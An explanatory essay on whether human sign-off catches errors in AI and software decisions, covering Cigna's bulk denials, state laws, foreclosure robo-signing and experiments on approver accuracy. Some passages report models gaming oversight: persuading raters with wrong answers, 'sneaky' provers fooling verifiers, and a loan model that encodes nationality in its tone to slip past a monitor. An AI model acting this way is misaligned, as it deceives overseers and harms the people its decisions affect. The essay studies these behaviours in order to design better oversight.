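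### A doctor who read the files

Some Cigna doctors reviewed individual files under time pressure. In Rucker and Armstrong's *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...* (2024), Debby Day, a former medical director, describes cases that nurses had recommended for denial. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, and another had recommended refusing a neck scan when the injury was to the hip. Day caught these errors because she read the files, but she completed fewer cases than most of her colleagues.

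Cigna sent its doctors a monthly spreadsheet with a score for each of them. The reporters could reproduce 87% of the scores by multiplying the number of cases of each type by the time allotted to that type, then dividing the total by the hours worked. Cigna allotted four minutes to a request for approval before treatment. A doctor who spent four minutes on each request would score 100%, while one who spent six would score 67%, even if the extra two minutes revealed errors. In 2020 Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk losing her job.

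Day said the quickest way to finish a case was to paste in the nurse's wording for a denial. She and another former medical director said colleagues called this "click and close". Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It replied that it forbids rubber-stamping, that approving everything would be faster still, and that it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing. But Day's manager had written in an email that case volume was one factor in raises and bonuses.

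### SB 1120 and other state laws

California's SB 1120 took effect on 1 January 2025. The law firm Reed Smith (2024) called it "both prescriptive and vague". State law already reserved medical-necessity decisions for licensed clinicians, according to a California Assembly analysis. The new law requires those clinicians to decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

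SB 1120 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", which would include simple code-matching software. That wording matters because Cigna (2025) denies in its court answer that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admits it has used PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

Several other states passed similar laws in 2025, two of which took effect in 2026.

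| State | In force from | Rule on denials | Check on the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | A clinician must consider the patient's history and circumstances | Insurers periodically review its accuracy |
| Texas | September 2025 | Software may not make the decision, even in part | The state may audit its use |
| Maryland | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | Insurers review its performance every quarter |
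| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the only basis for a denial | Insurers must disclose its use |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial and use independent judgement | None specified |

California and Arizona regulate both who reviews a claim and how, and under either law, signing 50 denials in ten seconds would be hard to defend. But none of the five requires an insurer to measure how often its doctors catch a wrong denial. California comes closest by requiring insurers to assess their own compliance, look for trends in complaints and correct problems, and its regulator checks compliance during periodic inspections. But the accuracy review covers the software, so an insurer could report that its tool is 97% accurate without knowing whether its doctors corrected any of the 3% it got wrong.

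### The foreclosure affidavits

Bulk signing can happen without AI. In about half of US states, a lender generally has to go to court to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. If the borrower doesn't dispute the facts, the lender can win without a trial by filing an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms the debt from personal knowledge. After the housing crash, lenders needed an enormous number of these affidavits.

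Jeffrey Stephan signed foreclosure affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, which collected payments on home loans. He testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, roughly one for every minute of a normal working month. In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for a Maine homeowner named Nicolle Bradbury, questioned him under oath. Stephan said he checked the borrower's name, the figures and his own authority to sign, but otherwise didn't know what an affidavit contained. He didn't check that the exhibits were attached, and he didn't sign in front of the notary who certified his signature.

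The judge set aside his earlier ruling against Bradbury, found that the affidavit had been filed in bad faith and awarded her legal costs. A Florida court had sanctioned GMAC over a similar affidavit in 2006, but the practice continued. Lawyers elsewhere obtained similar testimony from employees of other banks, and in the autumn of 2010 several of the largest lenders suspended foreclosures.

The foreclosure affidavits looked normal. Courts learned that they had been signed in bulk only when someone questioned the signers, which rarely happened because most homeowners never contested their cases. A lawyer who signs a court filing under Rule 11 usually faces an opponent with a reason to check it, but these signers usually didn't.

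In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required signers to base affidavits on their own review of reliable records. It also banned volume-based pay that encouraged haste over care, and appointed an independent monitor to oversee tests on samples of loans. The state insurance laws in the table contain no comparable ban, though Day's account suggests one would be useful.

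Most of the affidavits may have been right about the debt. Federal banking regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. In a small number of cases, the foreclosure should still have stopped, for instance because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy, and finding those cases was a good reason to have someone read the file.

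### Persuading an approver and bypassing one

In the experiments on human ratings, the models won approval by making wrong answers look right, which works only on people who look at the answers. An approver who signs without looking rejects almost nothing, so the detection rate (d) and the false rejection rate (r) are both close to zero. Under the approval formula, the approval rate is then close to 100%, whatever share of the outputs is correct.

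A firm in this position gains far more from getting more outputs signed per hour than from making each output more convincing. Suppose Cigna's doctors have 100 hours to review recommended denials. At four minutes per claim, they can review 1,500, and if they approve 90%, Cigna gets 1,350 denials. Perfectly persuasive recommendations would raise that to 1,500. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the same 100 hours would produce 300,000 denials.

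The pressure therefore affects the format of the denial. To sign denials in batches, a doctor needs a standard reason, a prewritten letter and an electronic signature that works for many claims at once. Batch signing is easier when each claim is small and the patient is unlikely to appeal. This doesn't require a model that learns, and an argument written for the doctor would only slow the signing.

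The two problems also leave different evidence. Time stamps can show that an approver spent only 1.2 seconds on each case, but they wouldn't have shown that the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues were misled, because those evaluators used all the time they had. Bypassing an approver's attention is easier to detect than misleading an attentive approver, if anyone examines the records, and it is also easier to prohibit.

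### Did the sign-off rule cause any of this?

One could object that the rules weren't to blame, because people simply failed to follow them. Neither problem would have arisen if Cigna's doctors had done the review that states required and the foreclosure signers had gained the personal knowledge that courts required.

This objection is largely right about the outputs. Nobody seems to have changed PxDx's list to make denials more acceptable to doctors. Without the rule, Cigna could have let the software deny the same claims alone, and van Terheyden would still have received a bill. The rule didn't make the denials less accurate. It even led Cigna to pay many small claims while the company followed it in the ordinary way.

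But the rule does explain the signatures, since Cigna had no other obvious reason to pass 300,000 denials through its doctors so quickly that their review added almost nothing. The company doesn't seem to have thought it was breaking the rule. A former executive who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that his team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. When a proper review costs more than a denial saves, and nobody checks anything but the signature, a firm has a strong incentive to find the cheapest act that counts as approval. The signature can also harm patients, because those who receive a letter signed by a doctor may assume that a doctor considered their case and decide not to appeal.

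Stricter enforcement would reduce bulk signing, but it could also give insurers more reason to persuade doctors to approve denials. If doctors have to consider each patient's history, insurers will probably use AI to summarise it for them. A doctor with four minutes per case may read only the summary, and if it leaves out the one fact in the patient's favour, the denial would be easy to approve.

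## Ways to keep approvers informative

An insurer could make its doctors less dependent on AI summaries by having them read the patient's file and record a provisional decision before the software shows its recommendation. A design like this is meant to raise the detection rate (d) without raising the false rejection rate (r). Other designs make more outputs correct in the first place, which raises c, or measure d, r and c so that someone notices when they get worse.

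### A first judgement without the AI

A radiologist who records a broken rib before seeing the AI's draft is more likely to notice if the draft doesn't mention it. The hospital can also use these records to see how often its radiologists abandon their first answer for the AI's and, when later scans show which answer was correct, how often switching was right.

If approvers must record their own findings before they see the AI's draft, they do most of the work that the AI was meant to save. A radiologist could record only the main findings, but this would give less protection against errors in the rest of the report. An approver in a hurry can also enter "normal" every time and wait for the draft.

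Recording a first judgement doesn't stop people from deferring to the AI afterwards. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first estimated how likely each of a question's two possible answers was, then revised their estimates after discussing the question with a chatbot. They knew that the chatbot was usually right but not always. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

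The average probability that people gave to the chatbot's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the chatbot's. Each of the 192 people faced one wrong answer, and 72 rejected it, a detection rate of about 0.38. The 71% figure implies that people also rejected about 18% of the right answers, so their discriminating power, the difference between the two rates, was roughly 0.2. Even that overstates their ability, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot had given the right answer during the conversation.

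Everyone in this experiment recorded a first answer, so there is no comparison group of people who didn't. Their first answers were right only 55% of the time, and people who are nearly guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. A radiologist has more reason to trust a first reading, so recording it should be a much better defence against AI outputs built to be approved.

### Help for people who have seen the AI's answer

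Recchia and colleagues also tested whether seeing the case against the AI's answer helps. Before the conversation, half of the participants read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer. They did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, so the arguments seem to have raised d. But the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and they found no significant benefit across all questions (73% correct with the arguments, 69% without). Reading both sides also takes time, and a vendor could get around this safeguard by making the case against its own output unconvincing.

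A second experiment gave people far more time, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The researchers hired 106 freelancers who had done well in a trial version and gave them 48 questions each. Everyone saw an AI's answer and reasoning, which were again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list, written by the same AI, of things to look up to check its answer. Experts judged that whenever the AI was wrong, at least one suggestion was likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

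The group with the suggestions got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the group without them. After 20 minutes on each question, people did no better than if they had accepted every answer unread. The research also made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

Money made no visible difference either. In the first experiment, half of the participants knew about a possible £6 bonus for questioning the chatbot in a way that another AI could usefully imitate, and they did no better than the rest. In the second, later recruits earned an extra $15 for almost every right answer, but those without the suggestions still scored 74%. The researchers didn't assign the two pay schemes at random, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the explanation that these people were trying hard enough and didn't know enough law, surgery or Lojban to spot the errors.

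### Choosing which cases people decide

If human review improves some decisions and worsens others, an organisation could give people only the cases where they help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method for finding those cases. It works for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a statement is true. The AI's probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true are true.

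1. Give people many cases with known answers, and show them the AI's probability, x, for each one.
2. Calculate V(x), the share of cases that people get right at each value of x.
3. Compare V(x) with the accuracy of simply following the AI, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.
4. Let the AI decide where following it is more accurate, and give people the other cases.
5. Use the shape of V to decide how precisely to tell people the AI's probability.

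Real people often do worse than the AI in step 3, although a perfectly rational person never would, because they could always follow it.

For step 5, suppose that half of the remaining cases have a probability of 40% and half have 60%. The organisation could show people the exact figure or tell them "50%" every time. If people get 66% right at 40%, 68% right at 60% and 62% right at 50%, exact figures are better because people average 67% instead of 62%. If exact figures are better for every pair of probabilities, V is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), and the organisation should always show the exact figure. But precise information can make people put in less effort. If that effect is strong enough, V bulges upwards in places, and vaguer information works better there.

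The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on which cases the organisation has grouped together. If that is roughly true, one experiment can be used to predict the results of untried policies.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this with fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They could search online, but GPT-4o could not. They earned 35 cents per right answer plus a chance to win $20. On average, they took 47 seconds per statement and got 73.5% right, almost the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3%).

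The totals are similar, but people did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When GPT-4o gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people judged it correctly 62% of the time, while following the AI would have meant guessing. When GPT-4o gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement with a probability of 100% than on one with 50%.

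In the second stage, 2,000 new people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | Only the average for the cases they receive | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
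| People | One of three levels, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The best policy beat GPT-4o alone by 1.6 points, so people helped, but showing them the AI's probability on the hard cases added almost nothing.

A sign-off rule excludes the first two policies. Among the other three, hiding the AI's probability lowered accuracy by more than three points, although people spent slightly longer on each statement (48 seconds instead of 45). An organisation that hides the AI's output to get an independent first judgement should therefore still show it afterwards. The best formula for combining people's judgements with the AI's reached 75.3%, barely more than the best policy in the table, and the researchers warn that people might exaggerate their views if they knew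 a formula would use them.

People gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Correcting this would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Earlier research involving two of the same economists found that professional radiologists distrusted the AI but weren't overconfident. The best division of work for qualified approvers could therefore be quite different.

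Because V describes people and not the AI, the researchers could also use it to predict results with a newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, got 86.4% of the statements right by itself. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the cases, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people had to decide every case after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

It is hard to improve on a good AI's yes-or-no decisions because overruling a right answer always produces a wrong one. Suppose people reject half of Sol's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. Out of 1,000 statements, they would correct 68 errors and spoil 86 right answers, making the results worse despite a respectable discriminating power of 0.4. To help, they would have to reject wrong answers at more than six times the rate of right ones. With draft reports, a false rejection usually only wastes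 time, so review is easier to justify.

The method needs many cases with known answers, and any error the AI makes confidently gets no review. A vendor that wanted its software to decide more cases could overstate the software's confidence, so buyers would have to check the probabilities against outcomes themselves. Before the EU adopted its AI Act, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine recommended a randomised trial of human oversight for every high-risk use, which is similar to the second stage.

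Giving approvers fewer cases may also keep them motivated. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about focusing on borderline cases.

### Seeded errors

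Airport security routinely uses seeded errors. TSA's *Threat Image Projection* describes software that adds fictional guns and explosives to the X-ray images of real carry-on bags at US airports. The agency uses the results to assess individual screeners and plan their training, and expects the practice to keep them attentive. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists the fictional threats approved for screening equipment.

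Seeded errors measure d directly, which an approval rate can't do. They may also raise d, because approvers find errors often enough to keep looking. In airport security, showing each screener about 100 images of fictional threats produces a reasonably reliable score, provided the images are hard enough that screeners miss more than one in ten. The scores also predict how well screeners detect real banned items carried through the checkpoint in covert tests.

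Even an established programme can fail at record-keeping. In 2016 GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that airports weren't sending complete results to the national database, because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading.

Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make seeded errors for AI outputs. An organisation can alter an output to add an error, which is easy to do in large numbers but may look artificial. Or it can reuse errors that the AI really made and people corrected, which are realistic but limited in supply. An archive of corrections also contains only errors that someone caught, so a test based on it would probably overstate how well approvers catch errors. Adding errors that only an outcome audit uncovered would make the test fairer.

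A screener who misses a fictional gun endangers nobody, but an error planted in a signed medical report could harm a patient. The software therefore has to withdraw the report before another doctor can read it, or the hospital has to use old cases. Approvers also spend paid time checking test reports, which helps no current patient.

Tests that use seeded errors are easy to game if approvers can recognise the errors, or if a manager who wants good results chooses obvious ones. A developer who obtained the seeded errors could train a model to avoid exactly those errors. An approver could also catch every seeded error by rejecting everything, so a test needs to include correct outputs as well.

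### Blind re-review

How realistic seeded errors are depends on the skill of the people who make them. Having a second person re-review a random sample of approved outputs finds errors the AI actually made. The second reviewer judges each case without knowing what the first decided and, ideally, before seeing the AI's output. Radiologists used a version of this method in the First Read study.

Suppose an approver accepts 950 of 1,000 outputs and rejects 50. A second reviewer examines 190 of the accepted outputs, a fifth of them, and finds 10 errors, which suggests about 50 false approvals among the 950. If the reviewer also examines the 50 rejected outputs and agrees that all were wrong, the approver caught 50 of about 100 errors, so d is about 0.5. Without examining the rejected outputs, the reviewer could estimate the number of false approvals but not d.

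Re-review measures d and r, but it changes them only if approvers expect consequences or learn from the results. It is also imprecise when errors are rare. If a reviewer checks 300 approved outputs and finds nothing wrong, as many as 1% of approvals could still be false. Second reviewers also miss errors, especially if they see the same persuasive draft. The mammography audit partly avoids this problem by using biopsy results.

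Each re-review takes about as much work as a careful first review. Colleagues who check one another may be lenient, and using outside reviewers would make this less likely. An organisation could also quietly leave difficult cases out of the sample, which would be harder if a computer selected the cases at random.

### Paying for caught errors

Paying for accurate results costs more as AI improves, so Yin and colleagues propose paying approvers a bonus only when they correct an error deliberately planted in the AI's output. Approvers know the size of the bonus and how common planted errors are, but not which outputs contain them.

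In their simplest example, an approver who puts in effort e catches a share e of all errors, at a personal cost of e²/2. If a share ρ of outputs contains seeded errors and the approver earns a bonus b for each one caught, the expected bonus per output is ρbe, and the approver's best choice is e = ρb. With seeded errors in 5% of outputs and a bonus of 16, the approver catches 80% of errors. The AI's real error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the approver catches the same share even if the AI is almost never wrong.

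In the earlier example, a $2 check always catches an error. If one output in 20 contains a seeded error, a $40 bonus for each one caught makes it worthwhile to check every output. For 1,000 outputs, the employer pays 50 bonuses, or $2,000, whereas paying for accuracy would cost $200,000 if one output in 100 were wrong. Making the seeded errors would also cost money, but probably far less than the $198,000 difference.

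Yin and colleagues tested a larger scheme, which also chooses what to check, on election survey data and protein data. For the same statistical precision, it needed about 80% less money than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. The data were real, but the workers were simulated and behaved as the theory assumes, so the tests are weak evidence about human behaviour. A bonus also doesn't help approvers who can't recognise an error however hard they try, which may have been the problem in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues.

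The theory assumes that approvers never spoil a correct output. In practice, an employer could discourage needless changes by mixing in outputs it knows are correct and deducting money when an approver changes their meaning.

### Training for correctness and for checkability

All these designs target the approver. A developer can also change what the model learns, most simply by keeping approvals and edits out of the training signal. The model then can't learn from them which errors approvers overlook. This removes one reason for d to fall, though it doesn't raise d. It also discards genuine corrections, which could have raised c. The restriction is easy to get around, because a company that never trains on approvals can still release whichever version gets the most approvals.

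Rewarding verified correctness raises c directly, and in the control experiment by Wen and colleagues it produced far fewer additional false approvals than rewarding approval did. But it can make outputs harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on primary-school maths problems and rewarded it only for right answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, used several methods for the same problem and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, so the training raised c but probably reduced the approvers' discriminating power.

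To prevent this, the researchers trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, then earned rewards for solutions that convinced the verifier, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions and began the next round.

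Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, people could check them as well as the original model's solutions, although the new model solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than a model trained only for right answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

The researchers also tried rewarding a prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. Against some verifiers, this pushed the share of correct solutions below 20%. This shows that approval can rise without correctness, though the approver here was a small model. Verifiers from later rounds were harder to exploit.

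This kind of training needs problems with known answers, which are common in school maths but scarce in medicine. It also worked badly when the verifier was very small or as large as the prover. The training produces a model that is good at writing subtle errors as a by-product. That model could be dangerous, but it might also supply realistic errors to plant when testing approvers.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose splitting the work between two models to avoid the loss of accuracy. One learns only to find the right answer. The other, the "translator", puts the first model's solution into a form that is easy to check, without changing the answer. In a hospital, the radiologist would then check the translator's account, which would help only if it were faithful to the original solution.

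### When approval is the better reward

Rewarding an AI for known outcomes can also encourage behaviour that nobody wants. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action looks harmless but sets up a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it rewards early steps for good results later on. The paper's method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be, so later outcomes don't affect the reward for earlier steps.

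One of the tests was an invented loan review. The model first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. An automatic monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the "right" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time, so a model that found a way to convey the nationality would score higher.

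With ordinary training, the model learned to do this through its tone. The summary for a Welsh teacher, whom the data marked for approval, presented an income barely above expenses favourably. The summary for an English teacher with identical finances, whom the data marked for rejection, warned that the margin was extremely low. The monitor almost never objected. But when the researchers switched only the nationalities, the model's score dropped sharply, so nationality had been driving its decisions. With MONA, the switch made almost no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

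A loan officer who read only the summary would have found nothing to object to. Rewarding outcomes caused the problem here, because the outcomes in the data depended on nationality.

The overseer has to base approval on a forecast of the outcome, not on the outcome itself. In another version of the experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model used the summary to make the decision. The model again learned to pass on nationality, even though it was still rewarded one step at a time. This seems to conflict with the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which a chatbot became more honest when raters learned the outcome before rating it.

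The two results concern different problems. The shopping chatbot misled people in a single answer, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent that. Under MONA, a model still has an incentive to make each step look good to its overseer. A fluent draft report that omits a tumour also misleads in a single step, so rewarding verified correctness is the better remedy. MONA is more useful when a system takes several steps before anyone signs and can shape the evidence the approver will see.

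MONA also has a drawback, since a model can't learn a brilliant strategy whose value its overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a very powerful system could still exploit its overseer's approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced another of the original tests, a simple game in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera, and began to examine what happens when the approval comes from a trained model.

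### A worked review programme

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a radiologist's signature predicts that an AI-drafted report is correct. It collects 200 reports with seeded errors, including omissions and invented findings, and 200 reports that later scans or operations have shown to be correct. Someone other than the vendor chooses the reports. Over several months, the hospital mixes all 400 into its radiologists' ordinary work and withdraws each one after it is signed. A radiologist "rejects" a report with a seeded error by correcting the error, and a correct report by changing its medical meaning, not just its wording.

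| | Rejected | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 seeded errors | 130 | 70 | d = 0.65 |
| 200 correct reports | 16 | 184 | r = 0.08 |

These results are invented. The estimated discriminating power is 0.65 − 0.08 = 0.57. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is:

√[d(1 − d)/200 + r(1 − r)/200] = √[(0.65 × 0.35)/200 + (0.08 × 0.92)/200] ≈ 0.039

The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors on either side, is 0.49 to 0.65. The signatures are clearly informative, but more than a third of the seeded errors got through. The interval should be somewhat wider if radiologists differ a lot in skill, because the 400 results are then not fully independent.

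The hospital can now estimate its false approvals. If it produces 10,000 AI drafts a year and 5% are wrong, radiologists will sign about 175 of the 500 wrong ones, or between about 140 and 210 given the uncertainty in d. This assumes the seeded errors are as hard to spot as natural ones.

The 5% has to come from somewhere else. In principle, the hospital could calculate it from the approval rate, A, by rearranging the approval formula:

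c = (A − 1 + d)/(d − r)

If radiologists approve 89.15% of ordinary drafts, by the same definition of approval, c is 0.95. But small errors in r change this estimate a lot, so the true share of wrong drafts could be anywhere from zero to about 11%. Blind re-review or an outcome audit would give a better estimate. The formula cannot be used when d equals r.

The programme is too small to judge individuals. If 20 radiologists share the work equally, each sees ten seeded errors, and a personal detection rate of 0.65 has a margin of error of about 0.30 either way. The programme can roughly track the department as a whole. A fall in discriminating power to 0.51 next year could easily be due to chance, but a fall to 0.40 would be too large to explain that way, provided the new seeded errors were no harder than the old ones.
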